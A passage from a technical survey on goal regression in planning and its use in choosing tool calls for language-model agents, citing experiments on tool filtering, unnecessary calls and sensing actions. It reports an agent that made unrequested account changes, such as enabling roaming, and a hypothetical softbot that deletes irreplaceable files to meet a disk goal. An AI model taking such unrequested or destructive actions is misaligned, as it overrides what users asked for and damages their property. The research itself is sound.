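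Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, found that subgoals like these are common in regression and cause a lot of useless search. Their remedy was to look in advance for pairs of facts that can never be true together, called *mutex* (mutually exclusive) pairs. A pair qualifies if the two facts are not both true at the start and every action that adds one of them either deletes the other or has a precondition that is mutex with the other.

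In the phone example, `low_power` and `normal_power` form a mutex pair because the only tool that adds `low_power` deletes `normal_power`, and no tool adds `normal_power`. `low_power` and `cellular` are also a mutex pair because `low_power_on` deletes `cellular`, and `cellular_on` requires `normal_power`, which can't hold at the same time as `low_power`. A planner that knows these pairs can reject `send_text` as the last call after one step, since the subgoal before it contains both `low_power` and `cellular`. But finding every mutex pair is as hard as planning itself, so in practice planners find only some of them and fail to reject some impossible subgoals.

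The search also grows when there are several ways to achieve the same fact. If an assistant can get a phone number from the contacts, the clinic's website or an old email, the planner has three branches to search at that point. Four missing facts with three sources each give 81 combinations, not counting the possible orders of the calls. Checking for loops adds more work, because the planner has to compare each new subgoal with those before it.

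### The worst case

Bylander proved that deciding whether a planning problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and no known method solves all of them quickly. Planning is this hard even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The result applies to both forward and backward planners.

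A plan may be exponentially long, but checking whether one exists takes little memory. To find out whether $N$ steps can lead from one state to another, a computer tries every possible halfway state and checks each half the same way. Each round halves the number of steps, so the computer stores only about $\log_2 N$ states at a time. To show that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, Bylander wrote operators that imitate the steps of any computer with limited memory. Facts record which symbol is in each memory position, and a plan exists exactly when the computation accepts its input. Overwriting a symbol deletes the old one, so this construction needs delete effects.

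Deciding whether a plan exists is much easier when actions have no delete effects and their preconditions only require facts to be true. The computer can apply every action whose preconditions hold, keep the facts those actions add, and repeat until nothing new appears. If the final collection contains the goal, a plan exists. Because actions never remove facts, their order doesn't matter, and $n$ facts require at most $n$ rounds, so the procedure takes polynomial time. If preconditions can also require facts to be false, as when a tool for opening an account works only if the customer doesn't have one yet, adding a fact can block a later action. Deciding whether a plan exists then becomes *NP-complete*. A proposed plan is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly.

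Babu and Iyer's tool model belongs to the easy class because its calls only add facts. Experiments are needed to determine whether delete effects also cause trouble for language-model agents.

Finding the *shortest* plan stays hard even without delete effects. Suppose an assistant needs ten pieces of information and each of its tools returns three of them. Calling every tool is certain to work if any plan does. But deciding whether five calls are enough is harder, and problems of this kind are NP-complete even when the tools have no preconditions. An agent can therefore find a working plan easily, but may need far more computation to avoid unnecessary calls.

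These results describe the worst case, and many problems are easier. Sussman's puzzle belongs to a family of problems that a planner can always solve by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. The puzzle is computationally easy, but it shows a flaw in planners that finish one goal at a time.

### Why forward search overtook regression

Around 2000, planners improved greatly by estimating how far each state was from the goal and exploring the most promising states first. Refanidis and Vlahavas (2011) list seven such planners, starting with Drew McDermott's UNPOP in 1996. Some searched forward and others backward.

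Bonet and Geffner's forward planner, HSP, estimates distances by ignoring delete effects. The cost $c(p)$ of a fact $p$ is 0 if it holds in the current state, and otherwise

$$c(p) = \min_{a \,:\, p \in \mathrm{add}(a)} \Big( 1 + \sum_{q \in \mathrm{pre}(a)} c(q) \Big).$$

The estimated distance to a goal is the sum of the estimated distances to its facts. In the original dentist problem, the estimate is 2 for `event_moved` and 3 for `text_sent`. The total is 5, which is also the true length of the plan.

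A forward planner has to recompute these costs for every new state it reaches, which took more than 80% of HSP's running time. A backward planner needs to compute the cost of each fact only once, because its target is always the same initial state. Bonet and Geffner used this to build HSPr, a regression planner that generated search nodes six to seven times faster than HSP.

HSPr still didn't do better overall when Bonet and Geffner compared it with HSP2, a forward planner that used the same cost estimate and search algorithm. In Logistics, a package-delivery domain, HSPr was about four times as fast, though its plans were often longer. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, HSP2 solved all six problems, up to eight disks, while HSPr solved only the three smallest. HSP2 also solved all three problems about changing a flat tire, while HSPr solved just one. With a more thorough search for mutex pairs,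 HSPr solved all three, so impossible subgoals had caused at least part of its difficulty.

The phone example shows how such subgoals distort the estimate. For the goal {`low_power`, `text_sent`}, putting `send_text` last leaves {`low_power`, `phone_number`, `cellular`}, with an estimated cost of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Putting `low_power_on` last leaves {`text_sent`}, also with an estimated cost of 3. The dead end and the right choice get the same score because the estimate ignores deletions. A forward planner can also run into dead ends, but it never considers a state that can't occur. It also recomputes the costs in each new state, which gives it a chance to correct earlier errors.

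An older argument for regression was that it leaves fewer choices, since most executable actions have nothing to do with the goal. Bonet and Geffner's measurements only partly supported this. In the blocks domain, the planner averaged 17 to 85 options per step going forward and 5 to 12 going backward, depending on the problem, but the backward planner HSPr did no better than the forward planner HSP2. HSPr did better in Logistics, even though forward search often had fewer options there.

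Forward search then took the lead in competitions. At the 2000 planning contest, the forward planner FF by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel came first among twelve fully automatic planners, solving almost all the problems very quickly. This result doesn't isolate the effect of search direction, because FF also had a better distance estimate than HSP, a different search method and a way to discard unpromising states early.

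Some researchers used both forward and backward reasoning. The planner in McDermott's *Using Regression-Match Graphs to Control Search in Planning* (1999) builds its plan forward and estimates the remaining work by reasoning backward from the goal through a graph of subgoals. Patrik Haslum entered essentially the same planner twice in the 2008 planning competition, once searching forward and once backward, citing experimental evidence that some domains suit one direction better than the other.

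*Revisiting Regression in Planning* (Alcázar, Borrajo and colleagues, 2013) said that researchers had largely abandoned backward search, and reconsidered it in light of a decade of progress on forward planners. Its regression planner, FDr, inferred some of the facts that a subgoal leaves open. This let it detect impossible subgoals that can't be found by checking for mutex pairs, which are pairs of facts that can't both be true. For example, in a domain where robots paint floor tiles and can't drive over wet paint, a subgoal might have a robot on one tile and every other tile either painted or empty. No two of these facts contradict each other, but the subgoal is impossible if there is a second robot, because it would have nowhere to stand. FDr generally outperformed HSPr, an earlier regression planner, but forward planners still did better in most domains.

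Planning speed matters less for a typical tool-using agent. The dentist request takes five calls, compared with at least 255 moves for eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, so a planner could solve it almost instantly by searching forward or backward. A developer can also find a plan by forward search and then regress the goal through it, as Chen and colleagues do with finished plans.

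## When a plan calls for a tool: relevance, executability and timing

A valid plan specifies which tool calls to make, but an agent carrying it out still has to decide at each moment whether to make a particular call. Goal regression gives an exact test for this because it computes what must be true after each call for the rest of the plan to work.

### The rule for calling a tool

Let $s$ be the current state, $a$ a possible call, and $r$ the set of facts that the rest of the plan needs immediately after $a$. If $a$ is the last call, $r$ is the goal $G$. The agent should make the call only if four conditions hold:

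1. **The goal doesn't hold yet** ($G \not\subseteq s$). Otherwise the empty plan is valid, and any further call is unnecessary.
2. **The call adds a fact in $r$ that is missing from $s$.** If nothing in $r$ were missing, the agent could go straight on to the rest of the plan.
3. **The call deletes nothing in $r$.** Otherwise a later step, or the goal itself, would lack a fact it needs.
4. **The call's preconditions hold now** ($\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$). Otherwise the call fails.

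For the rest of the plan to work, the call must also supply every fact in $r$ that is missing from the current state $s$. In regression notation, the condition is $\mathrm{regr}(r, a) \subseteq s$.

At the start of the dentist task, `search_events` meets all the conditions. The rest of the plan needs `event_id`, `new_time`, `clinic_name` and `normal_power`, and the call adds `event_id`, the only one missing. `update_event` fails the fourth condition because the assistant doesn't have the identifier yet. `create_event` fails the second because nothing in the plan needs its effect. `low_power_on` fails the third until the assistant has sent the text, and the second after that.

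Several calls can pass at the same time. `find_contact` and `cellular_on` also pass at the start, because each comes first in some of the 20 valid orders. The rule does not determine which passing call to make.

### Four meanings of "relevant"

When developers call a tool relevant to a request, they may mean any of these:

- **Topically related:** the tool's name or description resembles the request.
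- **Executable:** its preconditions hold now.
- **On a plan:** it belongs to some valid plan from which no step can be removed. Without that restriction almost any harmless tool would qualify, since a valid plan may contain unnecessary steps.
- **A landmark:** every valid plan uses it.

Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) also applies the term to actions, which is the sense used here for tools. At the start of the dentist task, the tools compare as follows:

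| Tool | Topically related | Executable | On a plan | Landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_events` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `update_event` | yes | no | yes | yes |
| `find_contact` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `cellular_on` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `send_text` | yes | no | yes | yes |
| `create_event` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `low_power_on` | no | yes | no | no |

`cellular_on` is the opposite of `create_event`: the request never mentions a connection, yet no plan works without it.

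Every tool in the table that is on a plan is also a landmark, because only one tool supplies each missing fact. Suppose a web search could also find the clinic's phone number. `find_contact` would still be on a plan, but it would no longer be a landmark, since the assistant could search the web instead. The fact `phone_number` would still be a landmark. Planners can also record that a plan needs at least one of several alternatives. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) calls a set of facts with this property a *disjunctive landmark*.

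To test whether a tool is a landmark, a program can remove it from the catalogue and check whether a plan still exists. In general this is as hard as planning, but it is quick when tools have no delete effects. The test is meaningful only if the task has a solution. If the phone is stuck in low battery mode, no plan exists, so every tool counts as a landmark, including `create_event`.

A tool can be a landmark without being the right next call. Every plan uses `send_text`, but none can start with it. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also look for *necessary orders*, where one fact must be true immediately before another becomes true. In the phone example, `cellular` must be true immediately before `text_sent` becomes true.

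### Choosing the next call while a plan runs

Unexpected things often happen while a plan is being carried out, such as a connection dropping or the user doing part of the job by hand. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, addressed this for the robot Shakey. For each remaining part of the plan, their program PLANEX stored in advance a record of what that part needed, called a *kernel*. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, computed the kernels backward from the goal, which amounts to applying the regression formula to a finished plan.

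For the plan `search_events`, `update_event`, `find_contact`, `cellular_on`, `send_text`, the kernels are the subgoals that regression produced:

| If these facts hold | Do this next |
|---|---|
| `event_moved`, `text_sent` | stop |
| `event_moved`, `phone_number`, `cellular` | `send_text` |
| `event_moved`, `phone_number`, `normal_power` | `cellular_on` |
| `event_moved`, `clinic_name`, `normal_power` | `find_contact` |
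| `event_id`, `new_time`, `clinic_name`, `normal_power` | `update_event` |
| `date`, `description`, `new_time`, `clinic_name`, `normal_power` | `search_events` |

Before every step, PLANEX checks the kernels from the end of the plan to the beginning, which here means from the top row down. It runs the action for the first kernel that holds, and asks for a new plan if none does. When everything goes as expected, this simply runs the plan in order. Otherwise there are three possible outcomes:

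- **It skips calls that have become pointless.** If the user has already moved the appointment by hand, the first kernel that holds is the one for `find_contact`, so the assistant makes neither calendar call. If cellular service is already on, it skips `cellular_on` as well.
- **It repeats a call whose effect was lost.** Suppose the connection drops just before the text goes out. The kernel for `send_text` no longer holds, but the one for `cellular_on` does, so the assistant switches the service on again.
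- **It replans when it can't continue.** If someone turns on low battery mode before the assistant has sent the text, `cellular` and `normal_power` both become false, and every kernel except the goal needs one of them. On a phone where the assistant can turn low battery mode off again, a one-step plan makes the kernel for `cellular_on` true and the old plan resumes.

Fikes illustrated relevance, executability and timing with a robot that must push three boxes together using a faulty map. The robot bumps into a box missing from its map and repeats its approach by another route. It then discovers that two of the boxes are already side by side and skips the push to join them. When it finds a door closed, it plans a detour through two other doors and finishes with the last step of the original plan.

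The rule sometimes triggers unnecessary replanning. Suppose the clinic already has the text, the phone is in low battery mode, and the appointment still has to be moved. The two calendar calls would complete the task, but the kernel for `search_events` includes `normal_power`, which was needed only for sending the text. No kernel holds, so the program requests a new plan.

PLANEX stored the kernels in a *triangle table*, with a row for each action and a column for each earlier action that supplies something. In the phone example, `phone_number` goes in the row for `send_text` and the column for `find_contact`. Many facts belong to several kernels, and the table lets the program check each fact only once. If `normal_power` is false, the program can rule out four kernels at once. A later blog post with the same title as the 1972 article, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, credits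 Christian Fritz's thesis with connecting these tables to goal regression. Waldinger formally defined goal regression only after the 1972 article.

The method depends on knowing the true state. If `send_text` delivers the message but the response times out, the assistant's records won't include `text_sent`, and the rule will make the assistant send the text again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) addresses this with a wrapper that checks whether a call has already had its intended effect before the agent retries it. These checks are themselves tool calls, but they only gather information.

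### Do language-model agents follow the rule?

An agent that followed the rule would call a tool only when the call had a purpose and the call's preconditions held, and it would stop calling tools once the goal held. Adding irrelevant tools to its catalogue would do no harm, because regression from the goal never reaches them. In experiments, language-model agents have departed from each of these predictions.

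Unnecessary calls are common. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of questions that require long chains of searches and other tool calls. They counted a call as removable if deleting it, or merging it with a neighbouring call, left the evidence for the answer intact. They found that 68.0% of all calls were removable and that 82.8% of runs contained at least one. In some runs, the agent repeated calls until it reached the limit and could not answer. *AgentLoop* (2026) also describes agents that keep calling tools after the result has stopped changing. The 68.0% figure overstates how often agents call tools without good reason, because it includes searches that found nothing new but may have been reasonable to try.

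Agents also act too early. *MANTRA* (2026) tests agents against written manuals that specify which calls to make. Of the failed checks, 58% were required calls that the agent never made, and only 2% were calls in the wrong order. Models tended to make changes without first running the lookups the manual required. *ToolGate* (2026), a system that checks contracts before and after each call, attributes 17.6% of its rejections to failed preconditions. The most common cause was an invented argument, such as a file identifier the model had never looked up.

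Checking preconditions doesn't stop a call that is possible but unwanted. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that in simulated telecom support, the open model Qwen3-235B made changes outside the reference solution in 54% of 114 conversations. The state allowed all of these changes, but the user had requested none of them. The most common was turning on roaming. Like `create_event`, these calls were executable but not part of any plan.

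Irrelevant tools can make a model's answers worse even when the model doesn't call them. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions with no tools available, then again with one tool from the same field that couldn't answer them. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Without a tool, for example, it could name the instrument that measures wind speed, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected. Adding a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers.

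Large tool catalogues seem to affect newer models less. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant tools to 47 tasks in simulated apps. With more than 300 tools, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely kept their performance.

In the same experiments, Gemini 3 Flash completed 55.31% of the tasks when it could see every tool, but only 13.47% when a program limited it to the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the request. The likely reason is that matching by topic misses prerequisites, as it would miss `cellular_on`. Letting the model search for more tools as it worked raised the figure to 36.88%, still below the result with every tool visible. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that a similar search feature had the opposite effect, raising Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy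 from 79.5% to 88.1% in internal tests with large tool libraries. Search on demand can therefore help, but how much may depend on whether the tasks involve prerequisites that a model wouldn't think to search for.

### Causal Minimal Tool Filtering

A developer can enforce the rule by controlling which tools to show the model. In Babu and Iyer's *Causal Minimal Tool Filtering*, a program uses contracts to find a shortest sequence of tools from the current state to the goal before each step, and shows the model only the first tool. The model fills in the arguments, the program updates the state, and the process repeats. Once the goal holds, the program shows no tools. Fikes and colleagues had rejected replanning after every step because it took too much computation, but it now takes little for requests of a few calls.

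Babu and Iyer tested the filter on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a catalogue of 100 tools. The catalogue included near-duplicates, risky tools such as `delete_file`, and tools from unrelated fields. Four models attempted every task under each of six filters, for a total of 2,448 runs. The averages were:

| Tools shown to the model | Number per step | Success | Wrong calls per task | Premature calls per task | Tokens per task |
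|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 24,569 |
| 5 best keyword matches | 5 | 0.61 | 2.36 | 0.03 | 4,407 |
| 10 best keyword matches | 10 | 0.72 | 1.93 | 0.06 | 5,039 |
| All executable tools | 5.73 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 0.00 | 4,354 |
| All tools on a shortest path | 1.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2,555 |
| Next tool on that path | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,405 |

The filters correspond closely to the different meanings of "relevant". Selecting tools by topic or by executability alone did worse than showing every tool, while selecting by plan nearly eliminated failures. Showing only the next tool improved little on showing the whole path.

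Surprisingly, success was lower when the menu listed only executable tools than when it listed 100 tools, even though the shorter menu always included the correct next tool along with about five others. A shorter list therefore doesn't improve success by itself. Success may have dropped because hiding `update_event` also removes a clue that the agent should start with `search_events`. Most of the token savings, however, come from the shorter list. Listing only five keyword matches already cut tokens by 82%, compared with 90% for the full method.

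The success rate of 0.99 mainly shows that the filter works when its information is perfect. Babu and Iyer wrote the contracts, goals and correct sequences themselves, and used simulated tools that returned fixed outputs. The experiment doesn't test whether software can learn contracts, as *Contract2Tool* attempts to do, or infer goals from requests. It also doesn't test what happens when a tool fails and the menu contains no alternative. Babu and Iyer suggest adding a few recovery tools in such cases.

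A menu with one tool also leaves the model almost nothing to choose. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measure how well a program selects tools by comparing it with chance:

$$\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{obs}}}{P_{\text{rand}}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the menu contains the right tool, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ is how often a random menu of the same size would. Showing all 100 tools scores 0 bits, because any menu of that size contains the right tool. A program that always shows only the right tool scores $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. The model could pick at random from that one-tool menu and never be wrong, so the low number of wrong calls is due to the filter and is little evidence of the model's judgment. Repantis and colleagues also found a benefit when the model still had to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1%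 of the time from lists whose length varied with the request, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools.

Babu and Iyer also define a wrong call strictly. Each task has one correct sequence of calls, so any other route to the goal counts as an error. With all tools visible, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task despite making an average of 1.10 "wrong" calls.

The filter raised the success rates of two of the four models, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.48 to 0.94 and Nova 2 Pro Preview from 0.83 to 1.00. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 already completed every one of these simple tasks with all 100 tools visible, so their success rates could not improve. For Sonnet 4, the filter still removed the remaining wrong calls and reduced tokens from 24,858 to 1,819 per task.

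The experiment supports choosing tools from a plan, but it provides no evidence for planning backward in particular. The filter searches forward from the current state, and a regression planner using the same contracts would find equally short plans.

The contracts also have no delete effects, so the filter can't enforce the third condition of the calling rule. Suppose the user wants to text the clinic and leave the phone in low battery mode. If calls only add facts, `find_contact`, `cellular_on`, `send_text` and `low_power_on` reach the goal in eight different orders, all equally short. On the phone, only the two orders that end with `low_power_on` work. The filter can't distinguish these two from the other six, so it could begin by showing the model only `low_power_on`.

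## Calls that fetch missing information

Many tool calls only look something up. In the dentist task, `search_events` returns an identifier and `find_contact` returns a phone number, and neither changes the calendar or the phone. Basic STRIPS doesn't account for such calls, because its closed-world assumption treats every unlisted fact as false, which leaves nothing to find out. The planner would never call a tool that checks the signal, because checking doesn't switch anything on.

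The dentist contracts avoided this problem by treating the assistant's possession of a phone number or an identifier as an ordinary fact. This works as long as every lookup succeeds. An agent needs a way to represent what it doesn't know if its lookups can come back empty or if it starts without knowing the phone's settings.

### Knowledge preconditions and sensing actions

Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that an agent with incomplete knowledge has to consider whether it has the information to carry out a plan, as well as whether the plan's physical prerequisites hold. To text the clinic, the assistant needs a connection, which is a physical prerequisite, and the clinic's number, which is a *knowledge precondition*. The clinic has a number whether or not the assistant knows it, so the precondition is that the assistant knows what the number is.

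A *sensing action* is an action taken to change what the agent knows. For example, checking the signal achieves "the assistant knows whether cellular service is on", and calling `find_contact` achieves "the assistant knows the clinic's number".

In the usual formal account, an agent knows something if it is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information. Before calling `find_contact`, the assistant can't rule out any of the numbers the clinic might have. The call's response rules out every situation except those with the actual number. In 1993 Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque built this account into the situation calculus and showed how to regress a goal about knowledge through a sensing action.

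Let $K\varphi$ mean that the assistant knows $\varphi$. Suppose an action senses whether $f$ is true and changes nothing else. Leaving the action's own preconditions aside, the assistant knows $\varphi$ afterward exactly if this holds beforehand:

$$(f \land K(f \rightarrow \varphi)) \ \lor \ (\neg f \land K(\neg f \rightarrow \varphi)).$$

In words: if $f$ is true, the assistant must already know that $\varphi$ holds whenever $f$ does. If $f$ is false, it must already know that $\varphi$ holds whenever $f$ doesn't. For a tool that checks the signal, this gives:

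| Goal after checking the signal | What must hold before |
|---|---|
| the assistant knows whether `cellular` is true | nothing |
| the assistant knows that `cellular` is true | `cellular` |
| `cellular` | `cellular` |

The check always shows whether the service is on, so a goal of knowing whether it is on requires nothing in advance. A goal of knowing that it is on requires the service to be on already, which the assistant can't tell before checking. A plan therefore can't rely on the check to return a particular answer. Checking doesn't change the phone, so any ordinary fact the plan needs after the check must already be true before it.

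Values work the same way. The assistant will know the clinic's number after reading it, whatever the number is, so we can replace "knows the clinic's number" in the subgoal with the precondition of `find_contact`, knowing the clinic's name. The original regression replaced `phone_number` with `clinic_name` at this step, so the shortcut in the contracts was correct, provided the clinic is in the contacts.

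The rule for calling a tool also applies to lookups. A lookup is worth making only if a later step or the goal needs the answer and the assistant doesn't have it yet.

### Branching plans and replanning

An assistant can plan to text someone before it knows their phone number. The plan can contain `send_text` with a variable for the number, which the response from `find_contact` fills in, so the same sequence of calls works for any number. Other unknowns don't need a lookup. If `cellular_on` does no harm when the service is already on, the assistant can call it without checking. A plan that works however the unknowns turn out is called *conformant*.

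A plan needs branches when the result of one call determines which call should come next. If `find_contact` finds no entry for the clinic, the assistant might have to search the web or ask the user. A *contingent* plan covers each possibility in advance. Each yes-or-no unknown can double the number of branches, so ten unknowns could require 1,024. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) considered contingent planning appropriate for critical settings with irreversible actions, but found the growth in planning time daunting.

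An agent can interleave planning with execution by looking up the missing information, then planning the rest once it has the answer. *Information gathering plans with sensing actions* argues for a similar approach when agents retrieve data from many sources. Too many sources may be relevant for an agent to choose an efficient set before it starts, so it should use what it learns along the way.

An agent that acts before its plan is complete may do something it can't undo. Golden and colleagues illustrate this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man has to choose between doors and dies if he opens the wrong one. Opening the right door is a winning plan, but no planner can guarantee to find it, because the only way to learn what is behind a door is to open it. The usual definition of completeness, that the planner finds a valid plan whenever one exists, therefore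 doesn't fit an agent that has to act to learn. The same difficulty arises with any tool that deletes files or sends messages, because the agent can't undo those calls if it learns something new afterward.

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that processes both images and text first explores a scene to gather the facts the task needs. The system then treats its best estimate of the scene as certain and plans from there. This keeps the planning problem simple, but the system makes no further observations while carrying out the plan, so it can't correct mistakes made during exploration.

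### The softbot

In the early 1990s, a group at the University of Washington built agents that planned how to look up information using real software. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a "softbot", or software robot, whose tools were UNIX commands and the internet services of the time. Each tool came with a description of what had to be true before it was used and what using it would do.

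One of these tools was `netfind`, which looked up email addresses. Its contract required a person's first and last name, and either their city or their institution. Suppose a user wanted the email address of the researcher David McAllester. The softbot had his name but not his institution, so finding the institution became a subgoal. It would search bibliographic databases for a technical report by McAllester, take the institution from the report, and pass it to `netfind`. The planner gets to technical reports, which the request doesn't mention, by working backward from the missing input.

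The softbot could also try another method when a lookup failed. If it couldn't find a graduate student's phone number, it would identify the student's office-mates and look up their numbers, using a rule that people in the same office share a phone. Developers could add a new service by writing its contract and some rules to guide the search.

Much of the work went into deciding what the user meant. Etzioni and Weld discuss the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). Even if the softbot has a record of only one Mitchell there, there may be others, so it runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu` to list them all. It records that its list of Mitchells at CMU is now complete, and asks the user to choose only if there are several. Asking immediately would be simpler, but it would annoy a user whose description already picked out one person.

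Some lookups take more effort than asking the user. If the user leaves out CMU, the softbot would have to search the whole internet for people named Mitchell. Before it starts, it estimates how much effort resolving the ambiguity would take. If the estimate is high, it asks the user for the person's workplace, city or field.

Etzioni and Weld also saw that a valid plan could do damage. A softbot told to reduce disk use below 90% could do so by deleting irreplaceable files. Regression checks only that the plan achieves the stated goal, so the goal or the contracts must include anything else the user wants to protect. Etzioni and Weld proposed that a softbot should refuse to make destructive changes and put things back as it found them, but they had not yet implemented these ideas.

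### Redundant lookups and local closed worlds

XII, the planner that Golden and colleagues built for the UNIX softbot, treats a fact missing from its records as unknown. This creates a new problem, because the agent has to decide when to stop looking. In their example, a user wants an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. The softbot contacts the airline and finds nothing at that price. Unless it has a record that the airline's answer covers every Alaska flight, it has to try the travel agents too, and it may contact the same agent several times through different directories.

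The remedy is to record where the agent's information is complete. The UNIX command `ls -a` lists every file in a folder. If it returns `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex` for `/tex`, the agent also learns that the folder contains no other files. It can't store this as separate facts, because there are infinitely many possible file names. Instead, XII stores a single statement that its list of files in `/tex` is complete. Golden and colleagues call this *local closed-world information*, because it applies the closed-world assumption only where the agent has evidence for it.

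To decide whether a fact is true, XII goes through these steps:

1. If its records list the fact as true or false, it uses that answer.
2. Otherwise, if a completeness statement covers the fact, the fact is false.
3. Otherwise, the fact is unknown, and a sensing action may be worthwhile.

An action can make complete information incomplete, much as a delete effect removes an ordinary fact. Suppose the agent knows the length of every file in a folder. Compressing one of the files makes its length unknown, and moving in a new file adds a length the agent may not know. Moving a file out leaves the information complete. XII checks for such losses while it plans, so it won't schedule the compression between measuring the files and using the measurements.

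Completeness also matters for goals that contain the word "all". To print every file in a folder, the agent has to know that it hasn't missed any. XII lists the folder first and then plans to print each file it finds. Sometimes the agent can skip the lookup by using a single command. For example, `chmod g+r *` makes all the files in a folder readable to a group of users, so the agent doesn't need to know which files are there.

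XII omits any lookup whose answer its records already contain. It applies this test while planning as well as just before each call, because a redundant lookup may have preconditions of its own, and the agent could waste many calls achieving them. Golden and colleagues gave the softbot two sets of file-search and file-moving problems, with and without local closed-world information:

| Problems | Local closed-world information | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
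|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 were solvable | yes | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22, of which 13 were solvable | no | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all solvable | yes | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14, all solvable | no | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Without this information, the softbot reached a time limit on nine problems, so the table probably understates the savings. A typical file search included 16 redundant folder listings. The benefit was much greater in the set with unsolvable problems, where the softbot otherwise kept searching.

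Language-model agents also make redundant calls, as in the runs that Ye and colleagues examined. A program could block some of these calls if a contract stated that a tool's answer was complete. This would work for a calendar or a contact list, but not for an open-ended web search or a tool that returns only the first ten results.

The method also assumes that nobody else changes the files without the agent's knowledge. The softbot relaxed this assumption by giving its records expiry dates.

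### Regression with a language model's judgments

A household robot may not know which objects are in a kitchen or which of them can clean a plate. Planners that replace every variable with a known object can't make a plan until the robot has found something to clean with. Lifted regression can plan before then because its steps contain variables.

Liu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Planning via Lifted Regression with LLM-Inferred Affordances for Embodied Agents*, combined lifted regression with a language model in a system called LLM-Regress. The language model first translates the user's request into a formal goal. The planner then regresses the goal through handwritten operators, using the standard relevance test. For a clean plate, the steps are:

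| Action chosen | Subgoal before the action |
|---|---|
| none yet | `isPlate(?p)`, `isClean(?p)` |
| `clean(?x, ?p)` | `isPlate(?p)`, `holding(?p)`, `canClean(?x, ?p)` |
| `pickUp(?p)` | `isPlate(?p)`, `canPickUp(?p)`, `canClean(?x, ?p)` |

The bottom row specifies that the robot has to find a plate it can pick up and something that can clean the plate. Facts such as `canClean` are *affordances*, which record whether an object suits an action. No one has to list them in advance, because once the robot has observed everything else that a subgoal requires, the program prompts the language model to identify which of the objects seen so far would supply the affordance. If the action then fails, the program records that the model's judgment was wrong.

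In one example, the robot has to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. It makes 15 exploratory moves, going to cabinets, stove burners and drawers, before it finds an egg on a countertop. The program queries the language model for an object that could heat the egg, and the model outputs the microwave. Three more actions complete the task. Regression determines what the robot needs to find, but the robot explores at random, so it goes to an empty cabinet before the countertop.

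Liu and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, and on two collections of tasks they made themselves, which require more varied judgments about objects. Every method used GPT-4o. The success rates were:

| Method | ALFWorld | ALFWorld-Afford | Tabletop-Afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Regress | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| ReAct with worked examples | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
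| Forward planner with affordances from GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ReAct with a description of the actions | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o choosing actions directly | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

On ALFWorld, LLM-Regress used about 500 tokens per task, compared with 40,000 for ReAct with examples. Part of its advantage came from the handwritten operators. But ReAct did much worse when a written description of the operators replaced its examples, so GPT-4o could not make good use of the operators without a planner.

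The forward planner's low score is weak evidence about the effect of search direction. The program gave the planner all the objects and their locations, but the language model had to list every affordance before planning began. Errors in this long list, including syntax errors, caused many of the failures. LLM-Regress queries the model only about the affordances in a subgoal, so the model has fewer opportunities to make a mistake.

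The planner depends almost entirely on the model's judgments about which objects suit which actions. Success on ALFWorld fell to 0.12 when the program treated every object as suitable for every action, and reached 1.00 when the judgments were perfect. The remaining failures therefore came from these judgments. Some were reasonable but didn't match the game's rules, such as the suggestion to cool bread with a plate.

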